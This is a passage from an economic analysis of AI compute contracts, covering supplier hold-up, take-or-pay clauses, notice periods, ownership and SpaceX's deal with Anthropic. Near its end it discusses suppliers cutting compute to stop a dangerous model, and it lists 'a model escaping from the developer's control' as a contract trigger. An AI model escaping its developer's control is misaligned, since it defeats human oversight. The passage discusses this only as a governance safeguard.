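Unlike a mill that supplies a baker with flour, a cloud company with its own AI models may gain when a developer it supplies runs out of compute. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, or about $269 billion in all, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In a draft of the prospectus described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic called all three companies investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors, with incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

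A supplier has more to gain by breaking its promise when it competes with the developer it supplies. In the previous section's modest example, the promise holds as long as the supplier can gain no more than 19 by breaking it. Suppose the supplier could gain 5 by renting the capacity to somebody else, and another 15 because the developer's users would switch to the supplier's own chatbot. The total of 20 exceeds the limit, so the supplier would break the promise.

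A supplier can favour itself without breaking a contract. In January 2026 Microsoft said that it gave its scarce chips first to its own products, then to its researchers, and then to cloud customers (The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*). Converge Digest reports that its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that its cloud business would have grown by more than 40 per cent if all the newly delivered chips had gone to customers. It actually grew by 39 per cent, so the difference may have been small.

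Customers with firm reservations can still demand what they reserved. The rest have to wait, and they can't easily tell whether a delay comes from the general shortage or from the supplier favouring its own products. An evaluator that rents modest amounts of compute as needed would probably have to wait.

However, a supplier that competes with an AI developer also earns money from that developer's success. Microsoft reportedly receives 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in addition to the cloud fees OpenAI pays it, though neither company has confirmed the share. The big cloud companies also own stakes in the developers they supply. A supplier that withheld compute from such a customer would reduce its own income, so it would need to expect a large gain for its own models to justify doing so.

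Anthropic has tried to reduce its dependence by writing software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It is also leasing equipment directly and paying other companies to provide the buildings and power, as UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) explains. But its largest equipment leases, worth about $161 billion in rent to the chip company Broadcom, are for TPUs, the AI chips that Google developed. Anthropic may therefore still rely on Google's technology even if it needs less of Google's cloud.

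### Very large and infrequent deals

By 30 September 2026, Anthropic had committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, some of them running to 2045. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. OpenAI's $730 billion of commitments is more than 14 times its annual revenue, although some of the contracts behind that figure state only a maximum. Companies further along the chain have made commitments on a similar scale. The Spokesman-Review's *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) reports that five large technology companies have signed leases, mostly for data centres, that have yet to begin.

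| Who made the commitments | Amount | What they cover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure | Financial Express |
| OpenAI | More than $730 billion | Contracts with five cloud and chip companies | *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* |
| Nvidia | $390 billion | Memory, manufacturing capacity and other supplies | Tom's Hardware |
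| Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | $1.09 trillion | Future payments on leases that have not begun | The Spokesman-Review |

Adding these sums together would count some of the money twice. When Anthropic pays Microsoft for compute, for example, Microsoft may pass some of it on to a landlord or to Nvidia.

The amounts have also grown quickly. Nvidia's supply commitments were $119 billion two quarters earlier. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, but a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The later figure may cover more kinds of infrastructure.

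The size of each payment matters because a supplier has less reason to protect its reputation when it has fewer future orders to lose. Suppose a customer will spend 120 over ten years. If it pays 1 a month, a supplier that takes the first payment and delivers nothing gains 1 and risks losing the other 119. If the customer pays everything at the start, the supplier can gain 120 and has no further orders to lose. Most compute deals fall between these two cases, because the supplier delivers capacity in stages and the customer pays as it arrives.

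Rare deals also give the parties little chance to build trust on smaller jobs first, which is how the manufacturers Bernstein studied built it. A developer that orders a whole data centre may discover its partner's weaknesses only after both have spent billions.

A company with a good reputation still can't pay money it doesn't have. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of Anthropic's largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, against revenue of about $68 billion a year at the latest quarter's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about 20 per cent below its internal plan, according to the report that Forlini describes.

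Neither company appears close to default. OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a person familiar with its finances, and Anthropic's revenue is growing fast. But a supplier gives less weight to future business with a customer if it doubts the customer will survive.

### Assets that age at different speeds

AI chips have an average economic life of three to five years, according to *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026), a market review by the law firm Clifford Chance. CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings* reports that Microsoft expects its servers to last six years. Buildings, their power connections and the leases on them last much longer.

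Oracle, for example, has signed $260 billion of leases that have yet to start, mainly for data centres. These leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, while its contract with OpenAI lasts about five years. Oracle has warned investors that its leases may not match its customers' contracts, which would leave it paying for the space if a customer didn't renew.

Suppose a building costs 100 and lasts 20 years, and the first tenant signs a five-year lease. Ignoring interest, a constant rent set to recover the cost over 20 years brings in 25 during the lease. When the tenant's chips are due for replacement, the owner still has 75 to recover, and the tenant can ask for a lower rent before installing new ones. If powered sites are scarce by then, the owner will have more bargaining power and may ask for a higher rent instead.

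A chip owner who is waiting for a building is in the weaker bargaining position. Chips become outdated even when they are switched off, so a chip with a four-year life loses a quarter of its useful time in a year's delay, while a 20-year building loses only a twentieth. A landlord or power company that controls the last missing piece could therefore ask the chip owner for a lot of money to avoid a delay.

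Chips have a short life, so buyers have to reorder, which helps enforcement. A chip supplier that behaves badly may lose the next order in a few years, whereas a landlord with a 20-year lease faces no renewal for a long time. But even a few years may be too long for the threat of losing an order to work, given the one-year horizon that Gil and Marion found among highway contractors.

### Governments at every stage

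A government can end or change a trading relationship that both buyer and seller want to keep. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion loss after restrictions on its H20 chip. Sales to China later reopened, but Chinese firms were then told to stop buying (TechRadar, *The world's biggest AI chip supplier faces massive risk*, 2025).

Data centres need permission to draw power from the grid, and the rules for getting it may also change. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity transmission between American states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026)).

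Governments can also single out a developer. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its ban on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal appeals court upheld a designation in September by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Government contracts bring in less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, but the company says in its prospectus that the effects could reach commercial customers and partners.

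The risk of government intervention weakens promises even if no government acts. In the modest example, a 15 per cent chance each year that a new rule will end the relationship reduces the value of future business from 19 to about 4.2, which is less than the 5 the supplier could gain by cheating. A supplier may also use a government's involvement as an excuse, since a customer can't always tell whether it withdrew because of a new rule or because it had found a better offer.

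Governments can make promises easier to check by requiring disclosure. American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose how much it owes and on what terms it can leave its main contracts, so outsiders know this about Anthropic. OpenAI has published no prospectus, and AIStockWire could find no cancellation terms for $688 billion of its contracts.

### Where the classic theory of hold-up fits

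The classic theory of hold-up, which economists such as Benjamin Klein and Oliver Williamson developed in the 1970s, focuses on assets that are worth much less outside one relationship, such as a factory that makes parts for a single car company. Rented compute often isn't specialised in this way. A cloud company risks little because it can rent a cluster of Nvidia chips to another customer soon after the first one leaves. The developer may not have any equipment made for it alone either, but it can still suffer from hold-up because of scarcity and timing.

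Suppose a developer spends 40 preparing a training run that will be worth 100, and keeps its software portable. If the market has spare capacity, the developer could move to another supplier at once and have 80 left after paying rent. Its present supplier would have no other use for the machines. The developer and its present supplier therefore bargain over 100 − 80 = 20, and if they split that equally, the developer keeps 90.

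In a shortage, moving to another supplier might mean waiting a year. By then rival models would have overtaken the project, and the developer would have only 20 left after rent. Another customer would meanwhile pay the present supplier 50 for the machines. The parties now gain 100 − 20 − 50 = 30 by staying together, and the developer gets half of that gain, which leaves it with 20 + 15 = 35. That is less than the 40 it spent, so a developer that foresaw the shortage would not start. The project would still have been worth doing, because it yields 100 and costs 90, including the 50 that the machines could have earned elsewhere.

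Portable software protects a developer only if the developer can find somewhere to run it. In a shortage, a guaranteed place in the queue or a long notice period may be worth more than portability.

Specially designed chips fit the classic theory better. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA considers Google's TPUs harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies use TPUs. When banks and an investment firm agreed to finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic, Broadcom promised to cover part of any loss if Anthropic stopped paying.

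Anthropic's other contracts show a similar pattern. It can't cancel its TPU leases unless there is a default, while its agreements for Nvidia chips, apart from Microsoft's, are among the easiest to leave. This roughly fits the theory, since a supplier whose equipment is hard to place with other customers has more reason to insist on a firm commitment. Competition may also explain some of the pattern. One analyst thinks Broadcom had to offer its guarantee because Nvidia also supports some customers' financing.

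The theory fits sites and grid connections best, because nobody can move them. When Microsoft pulled out of the Loughton project, Nscale could in principle have sent the chips to a customer elsewhere, but it could not have moved the land. A campus in Ohio will have nine buildings that OpenAI will lease for 20 years, almost exclusively for Nvidia equipment. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of payments there, as ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports.

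The guarantee makes the site safer to finance, but Nvidia now bears much of the risk that its own customer won't pay. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, points out that suppliers' guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

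## What can a contract for computing power secure?

A written contract adds a second penalty to the loss of future business, because the injured customer can claim damages from a court or an arbitrator. Let L be the sum that a supplier would have to pay for breaking its promise, and p the probability that it would actually have to pay. The supplier now keeps the promise as long as

D ≤ δS/(1 − δ) + pL,

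where D is still the one-time gain from the breach and S the yearly surplus from keeping the customer. In the last section's shortage, S fell to 0.2 and the future business was worth only 3.8 to the supplier. Reputation alone could not protect a customer whose capacity would fetch an extra 20 elsewhere. If the supplier also faces damages of 20, with a 90 per cent chance of having to pay them, it stands to lose 3.8 + 18 = 21.8 and keeps its promise.

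The probability p depends heavily on the contract's wording. It is low if a court can't tell whether the supplier broke its promise, and zero if the contract allowed what the supplier did.

### Length and notice: SpaceX and Anthropic

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The announcement did not include the deal's price, length or exit terms. Anthropic immediately used the extra capacity to raise its customers' usage limits, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

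Two weeks later SpaceX published the main terms in the paperwork for its share sale. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a passage with the terms given in section one ($1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a 90-day exit). The deal also includes a lower fee for May and June, and covers capacity at both Colossus and the newer Colossus II. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) based its headline figure on payments over the full three years.

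Elon Musk soon described a much shorter commitment, the 180-day lease mentioned in section one, and said that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, allowed either side to give 90 days' notice after three months. The deal could therefore end after about 180 days, which may be what Musk meant. A literal 180-day lease followed by 90 days' notice would last about 270 days. Under the prospectus's terms, Anthropic had a firm claim to six months of compute, worth at most $7.5 billion, or a sixth of the headline figure.

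SpaceX and Anthropic can each end their deal at short notice, so either can use that right to renegotiate the price set through 2029. SpaceX could give notice during a shortage of computing power and offer to continue at a higher price, and Anthropic could give notice during a glut and ask for a lower one. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports Musk's written statement of 1 June that the deal might be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price, or might end.

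The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, asked SpaceX on 29 May whether it had considered filing the agreements themselves. A company must file even a routine contract if its business depends substantially on it. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's lawyers replied that its business did not depend on these agreements, partly because either side could end them on 90 days' notice. The lawyers said that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or SpaceX could use it for its own models. The SEC released the correspondence on 13 July (McKenna and Usvyatsky, 2026, *Post-mortem*).

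By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had made a larger and firmer deal. Anthropic's prospectus describes spending of up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The first notice dates are now in January and March 2027, and Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the two agreements could therefore end around the end of April and the end of June.

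The $120.5 billion is a ceiling, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* points out. Even at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month for both agreements, Anthropic would pay $21.7 billion for the seven months from December to the end of June, less than a fifth of the ceiling. Still, Anthropic gained a valuable delay, because SpaceX could have given notice in the autumn under the June terms and must now wait until the new year.

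How much reputation adds to this protection depends on whether SpaceX's lawyers were right that it could easily rent the machines to others. If they were, SpaceX would lose little by dropping Anthropic. But SpaceX wanted to keep the contracts out of its public filings, which gave it a reason to play down its dependence. In the third quarter, one customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026) reports that another customer, the start-up Reflection AI, pays $150 million a month, also with a 90-day exit. SpaceX would need more than 20 customers of that size to replace $3.1 billion a month.

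According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts that circulated online in November, the deal would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. By mid-November there were no reports that either company had given notice.

A suitable notice period depends on how long the customer would need to move. A developer that needs nine months to find and prepare other machines, but gets only 90 days' notice, would be without that compute for six months. It can ask for longer notice, or spread its compute over several agreements that end at different times, so that it never has to replace everything at once. Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX do this to a small extent.

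### Take-or-pay

Notice mostly protects the party that would find it hard to move. A supplier that has paid for a building and filled it with chips may worry more that its customer will leave, as Microsoft left Nscale. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it.

Most of Anthropic's large contracts work this way. In September, about 80 per cent of the $518 billion it expected to spend with six partners was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference.

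Suppose a developer has promised to spend at least 10 a year on computing power but needs only 6. It owes 10 even if it leaves, so it can't get a discount by threatening to go. The supplier can then afford to build before it has earned anything from the site. The developer may also use its spare capacity for extra safety tests, which cost it almost nothing because it has to pay for the machines anyway. In a shortage, it will have little spare capacity.

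These contracts give the developer some protection in return. Mint's *Explained* reports that Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach (a serious failure to do what it promised). Such a clause helps if the supplier's duties are defined as precisely as the customer's. Public accounts of the deals give exact minimum payments but much less detail about how many working chips the suppliers must deliver and when.

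A third party can instead promise to pay for unused capacity. Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use through 2032, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). This lets CoreWeave buy chips with less risk that a departing customer will leave them idle. But a take-or-pay clause cannot make a bankrupt customer pay, which matters when customers promise to spend many times their yearly revenue.

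### Priority, acceptable use and audit

A customer may have a valid contract and still wait for machines because the supplier serves others first. CoreWeave's contract with Meta deals with this by defining reserved machines as those the customer alone can use. That definition is clear enough while everything works, but the parties also need a rule for when too few machines are available, for instance because the power supply fails.

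Suppose a data centre normally gives 40 units of compute to its owner's models, 40 to a developer and 20 to an evaluator, and a fault cuts the total to 80. If all three lose the same proportion, the owner gets 32, the developer 32 and the evaluator 16. If the owner keeps its full 40 and the other two split the rest in proportion to their usual shares, the developer gets about 27 and the evaluator about 13. A priority clause can require proportional cuts for everyone, or can put urgent safety tests ahead of everything else.

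Other clauses protect the supplier and the public from the customer. An acceptable-use clause lists what the customer may not do, such as carry out cyberattacks or pass its access to a barred user (diversion). An audit clause lets somebody check whether the customer is complying, which matters most for diversion because nobody involved is likely to complain.

Suppliers often can't see much of what customers do with their machines. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI covers a "bare metal" service, in which the customer gets whole machines and generally runs its own software on them. Closer inspection would help the supplier detect possible misuse, but it would also reveal more of the customer's secrets. Anthropic already warns investors that its cloud providers, which are also its rivals, have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows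 more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*). An independent auditor could inspect the records and tell the supplier only whether the customer had complied.

The public can't easily judge how well these clauses work. CoreWeave filed its OpenAI contract with the SEC but left out passages that it treats as confidential, and SpaceX has not filed its agreements with Anthropic.

### Correcting a breach, or paying for it

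Many contracts give a party time to correct a breach before the other can leave, because a breach can be accidental, as when a cooling system breaks down. Anthropic, for example, can end its Microsoft commitment only after an "uncured material breach", meaning a serious breach that Microsoft has failed to correct. The time to correct a breach also prevents either side from using a small fault as an excuse to leave a deal it regrets. Failures that can't be corrected, such as the theft of a model's weights, need a different rule.

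A contract may fix the damages for a breach in advance, for example at a set sum for each day without service, so that the developer doesn't have to prove how much it lost. But if the sum is too low, breaking the contract can be profitable. A supplier that can gain 20 by reselling the capacity and has to pay 5 in damages will resell it, even if the developer loses 60. Suppliers commonly insist on caps on damages, and courts in Britain and the United States may refuse to enforce a fixed sum that looks like a punishment. Even full compensation to the developer would not cover harm to the public, for example if the lost capacity had been running a safety test.

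A court can sometimes order the supplier to perform the contract. In a shortage, this may be more valuable to the customer than damages, because the customer may not be able to buy computing power elsewhere in time. But judges in common-law countries usually prefer to award damages, and may be reluctant to supervise a complicated service. A case can also take longer than the training run at stake. The parties can agree in the contract to use an arbitrator who rules within days, and can require the supplier to keep the machines running in the meantime.

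If the operator can't perform at all, someone else may have to take over. TeraWulf, which owns data centres, has leased space to the cloud company Fluidstack and given Google the right to pay the rent due and become the tenant if Fluidstack defaults. Two other companies obtained similar rights in August 2025.

A public body could hold the same kind of right over machines that evaluators need, provided it also had the staff, passwords and software to run them. The right would protect the public body if the tenant failed, but if the building's owner went bankrupt, that would raise further questions about who owns what.

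### Could SpaceX take the compute back if Claude harmed humanity?

Soon after the deal was announced in May, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, reports that this condition was not in the press release and that it was unclear whether it was in the contract. If the contract did not include it, a later post by one party would not normally change what both had signed. The companies have since amended the agreements, so the wording may have changed.

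There is a reasonable case for some condition of this kind, because a company that supplies compute may be one of the few able to stop a dangerous model quickly. Heim and colleagues suggest that such companies should cut off customers who break the rules. The difficulty is deciding when the condition applies.

Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" in February, but in May he said he had spent time with the company's senior staff and was impressed. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80 per cent chance of lasting two years and attributed the remaining doubt to Musk's habit of changing his mind.

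A court could establish that a criminal had used Claude in a cyberattack, or that Anthropic had switched off a safeguard. It would have much more trouble deciding whether humanity had been harmed. Almost any widely used model will have contributed to some harm, and people disagree about whether to count lost jobs or political bias. Even if Anthropic won the case, it might have spent months without the machines.

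A rival could exploit this uncertainty. Suppose that SpaceX would gain 20 by moving the capacity to its own Grok models, and would owe damages of 30 for breaking the contract. With a 90 per cent chance of having to pay, its expected damages are 27, more than the gain, so it leaves the capacity where it is. If a vague clause about harm gives SpaceX an even chance of persuading the court that it acted properly, its expected damages fall to 15, and it gains by reclaiming the capacity. Its reputation may also suffer less, since other customers can't be sure that its stated reason was false.

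The condition would matter most before the first notice dates or if SpaceX wanted to cut Anthropic off at once. After those dates, SpaceX can end the contract on 90 days' notice without giving a reason.

A better clause would name events that an outsider can verify. Examples might be a model escaping from the developer's control, or a serious attack made possible because the developer had removed a safeguard that it had promised to maintain. The decision would go to a panel of three experts whom the companies appoint when they sign. Each side would choose one, and those two would choose a chair with no financial interest in either company. The remedies could then become more severe in stages:

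1. The supplier gives the panel its evidence, and the developer has 14 days to answer and correct the problem.
2. If the panel agrees that a listed event has occurred, it can order closer monitoring or stop the particular model or use.
3. If the problem continues, the panel can let the supplier suspend part of the capacity, but not the part used for security and safety testing.
4. As a last resort, the panel can end the contract and set a period in which the developer can move its data and customers elsewhere.

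In an emergency, the supplier could stop a particular job at once, but it would have to restore service and pay compensation if the panel did not approve within 72 hours. The clause should also remove the profit from a false accusation. For a year after the supplier reclaims any capacity, the clause could bar it from using that capacity for its own models and require it to give any additional rent to independent testers, which would largely eliminate the gain of 20.

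Such a panel would need access to the developer's records, and it might be hard to find qualified experts without ties to the industry. The clause would also achieve little in a contract that either side could end after 90 days without a reason. A supplier with doubtful evidence would give notice to avoid the panel, so the parties would also need a longer commitment.

### Why companies reopen contracts

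Contracts stay incomplete partly because drafters don't foresee every event. They may also leave out events they do foresee, because bargaining over them would take too long or no court could verify the facts. Reopening a contract need not be hostile. SpaceX and Anthropic both accepted the changes to their agreements, which suggests each expected to benefit.

Contracts for older kinds of infrastructure have a longer record. Many of the long government contracts described in section one are concessions, in which the company running the facility usually collects charges from its users. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2008), in *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America*, studied 307 water and transport projects in five countries from 1989 to 2000. Companies and governments renegotiated more than half of the contracts. Renegotiation was less likely where a regulator already existed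 when the concession began, and more likely where the contract capped the company's prices.

A price cap leaves the company to bear an unexpected rise in costs, so it has more reason to ask for new terms. A company may also plan from the outset to renegotiate, because once construction has begun the government may find it too expensive to start again with someone else. Suppose that an honest bidder would need 100 to build and run a facility. A rival with the same costs might bid only 85, expecting a 60 per cent chance of obtaining another 30 after construction has begun. It expects to receive 85 + 18 = 103, so it wins the contract with the lower bid and still expects to make a profit.

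Compute buyers can sometimes move their work, and voters don't depend on them for water, but an evaluator that chooses the cheapest supplier for a five-year programme could have the same problem. It can ask how often a bidder has raised prices on existing customers, and can agree in advance how changes in some costs will affect the price. If electricity makes up a fifth of the cost, for example, a 10 per cent rise in the price of power might allow a 2 per cent rise in the rent. For larger surprises, such as a new export rule, the contract can require the parties to negotiate while service continues on the old terms. This gives the supplier less opportunity for hold-up, because it can't switch off the machines during the talks.

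### Combining a contract with an informal promise

A contract can be useful without covering everything. *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Threat-Point Effect* (Itoh and Morita, 2011) shows that a simple fixed-price contract can make an informal promise easier to keep. In the model, a buyer and seller trade repeatedly. Each time, the seller can make an investment that benefits only the buyer, and no court can check whether the seller made it.

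Suppose each year a cloud company can adapt a cluster to an evaluator's security needs at a cost of 10. The adapted cluster is worth 65 to the evaluator. Other customers would pay 50 for the ordinary cluster but only 35 for the adapted one, because the company would have to undo the changes. The work is worth doing because it yields a net value of 65 − 10 = 55, which is more than the 50 the ordinary cluster could earn elsewhere.

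First suppose there is no contract. The evaluator promises to pay 60, which covers the lost rent and the cost of the changes. Once the company has made them, the evaluator could offer just 35, and the company would have to accept. The evaluator would gain 25 by breaking its promise.

Now suppose that the two sign a contract for delivery at 50, and the evaluator informally promises a bonus of 10 for good security. A court will enforce payment of the 50, so the evaluator can gain only 10 by breaking its promise. The contract alone would not be enough, because the company would receive 50 whether or not it did the extra security work.

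If the evaluator keeps its promise, it gains 65 − 60 = 5 a year. With δ = 0.75, to allow for the risk that the relationship ends, this future gain is worth 5 × 0.75/0.25 = 15. That is less than the 25 the evaluator could gain by breaking an informal promise of 60, so it would not protect that promise, but it is enough to protect the bonus of 10. The contract and the informal promise together therefore secure the investment, which neither would have done alone.

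The result depends on the adaptation making the cluster less valuable to other customers. Suppose instead that the better security raised its value to them from 50 to 55. Without a contract, the evaluator would have to pay at least 55, so it could gain at most 5 by breaking its promise to pay 60. With a fixed price of 50 and a bonus of 10, it could gain 10 by withholding the bonus, so the contract would increase the temptation to cheat. A fixed-price contract is therefore more promising for specially isolated test machines than for improvements that any customer would pay for.

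### An option contract between two AI agents

The buyer's promise in Itoh and Morita's model works because the parties expect to trade again. In a single deal, an option contract could be used instead. It lets the buyer purchase at a set price after seeing what the seller has done, so the seller has to do good work to get the sale. But the buyer may be able to let the option lapse and then make a lower offer.

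*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested how AI models deal with this situation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol acted as sellers and buyers, instructed to maximise profit for their side. The seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a piece of equipment, which would raise its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else would pay anything for it.

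If the buyer has an option to purchase at $15,000 and the parties can't renegotiate, the buyer will purchase only an adapted unit, so the seller invests and earns $7,000. If they can renegotiate, the buyer can let the option lapse and then offer almost nothing, so the seller faces hold-up again and does not invest.

Yao and colleagues compared the agents with people who had played nearly the same game in an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz.

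| Contract | Human pairs in which the seller invested | AI pairs in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Automatic sale at a fixed price | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option without renegotiation | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option with renegotiation | 67.2% | 0% |

The human sellers invested more often with the renegotiable option than without a contract, although in theory the option should not have helped. Hoppe and Schmitz thought that the option price had given people a shared idea of what each side deserved. The agents did not behave as though they shared such an idea. When the researchers told buyer agents that the seller had already adapted the unit, none offered more than $1,000 for equipment worth $22,000.

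The instruction to maximise profit does not seem to explain the result, because sellers made the same choices in a further experiment without it. They also did not invest just because they saw an option, since no seller paid for the adaptation when the researchers lowered the option price until the buyer would purchase even an unadapted unit.

Each pair of agents played only once and had no reputation to protect. Companies that trade every year might instruct their agents differently, or overrule an agent that damaged a valuable relationship. The results also come from only two models and may not apply to every AI agent. But a company that lets agents negotiate its compute contracts should not assume that a price in the contract will create the sense of obligation it seems to create between people.

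The option without renegotiation worked every time, but it is hard to reproduce outside a laboratory because two companies can usually agree to replace their contract. Once the seller has invested, it may be better off accepting a poor offer than making no sale. The companies could give a third party, such as a lender, the right to veto price changes, but this would protect the seller only if the third party had its own reason to reject a low price.

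## What does ownership protect?

Even under a carefully drafted contract, a company may have to bargain with the other party over a machine it has already paid to adapt. Owning the machine changes the bargaining, because nobody else can then switch it off or rent it to another customer.

### The owner decides what the contract leaves open

Every contract leaves gaps, and where it does, the owner decides who may use the asset and how. This residual control is the basis of a theory of the firm that the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published in 1986, and that Hart and John Moore extended in 1990. The owner may never need to exercise this control, but both sides know what each would have left if their talks failed. That shapes the terms they agree on, and therefore who is willing to invest beforehand.

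In section one's example, a developer considered spending 70 on a safety-testing system that would be worth 100 on one supplier's cluster and 20 elsewhere. It would have kept only 60 after renegotiation, so it did not invest. If the developer owns the cluster, the supplier cannot withhold access, so the developer keeps the full 100 and builds the system. It must also buy the cluster, but it can settle that price before it starts work on the system.

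A drawback of changing the owner is that the former supplier has less reason to invest. Suppose its engineers could rewire the cluster so that the developer's other work ran faster. This would cost the supplier 10 and be worth 24 to the developer, but no court could judge whether the engineers had done it well. While the supplier owns the cluster, it does the work because it can bargain for half of the benefit, or 12. Once the developer owns the cluster, it can keep the improvement without paying, so the supplier doesn't do the work.

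Developer ownership is therefore worthwhile, because it secures the testing system's net gain of 100 − 70 = 30 and gives up the rewiring's net gain of 24 − 10 = 14. But if the rewiring were worth 60, its net gain would be 50, and the supplier should keep the cluster even though the developer would then never build its testing system. As a rule, ownership should go to the party whose investment matters more and is harder to specify in a contract. A cloud company that has learned to keep thousands of machines running may have a better claim than a developer that simply prefers owning to renting.

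Hart and Moore also showed that one party should own assets that are useless without each other. A powered building and the chips inside it nearly fit this description, since a developer that owns only the chips still has to deal with the landlord. The theory assumes that the two sides always reach a deal eventually, but in a real dispute the machines might stand idle for months, while a developer that owns both the building and the chips can keep working.

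### Developers' own data centres

SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, probably comes closest to a developer that owns the computers it uses, and no cloud company can take those machines away from it. Its computing capacity reached 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September 2026, nearly three times the figure a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reports that AI accounted for $16.4 billion of the company's capital spending in the third quarter.

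Most of SpaceX's AI revenue came from renting capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. Residual control protects SpaceX but leaves these customers exposed, because they have only the rights in their contracts.

Anthropic is trying to escape that position. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the Anthropic Direct programme as essentially Anthropic setting up its own data centres. But Anthropic will own little of them. Its partners find the land and power and manage the sites, and it leases the equipment for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion before interest. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, found that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had also signed leases that had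 not yet begun, worth more than 600 times that amount.

While it lasts, a firm lease protects a tenant from hold-up almost as well as ownership does. The landlord can't put another customer's work on the machines while the tenant pays. The two sides have to bargain again when the lease ends, but after five years most AI chips are near the end of their economic life, so less money is at stake.

Anthropic secures buildings first and commits to chips later. It can run its models on four families of chips, so a chip supplier that asks too much may lose the order. In Hart and Moore's terms, Anthropic is taking early control of the part hardest to replace.

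In return, Anthropic bears some of an owner's risks. Some of its power and site agreements last 20 years, and under some of these it pays for the fuel whatever the price. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-centre company's electricity payments. OpenAI has made a similar choice. Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, called the company's planned Ohio lease the end of a shift from building to renting.

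Developers lease sites partly because owning them is expensive. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to the newsletter thezvi, well under half of the rent it had promised on leases yet to begin. Leasing spreads the cost, but the developer then has to trust the security of sites managed by other companies' staff.

### Shares as hostages

A developer that keeps renting can instead give its supplier a reason to treat it well. The economist Oliver Williamson compared such arrangements to exchanging hostages. By "hostage" he meant something valuable that a party loses if it breaks the relationship. A supplier's shares in its customer can act as a hostage, because they lose value if the supplier cuts the customer off.

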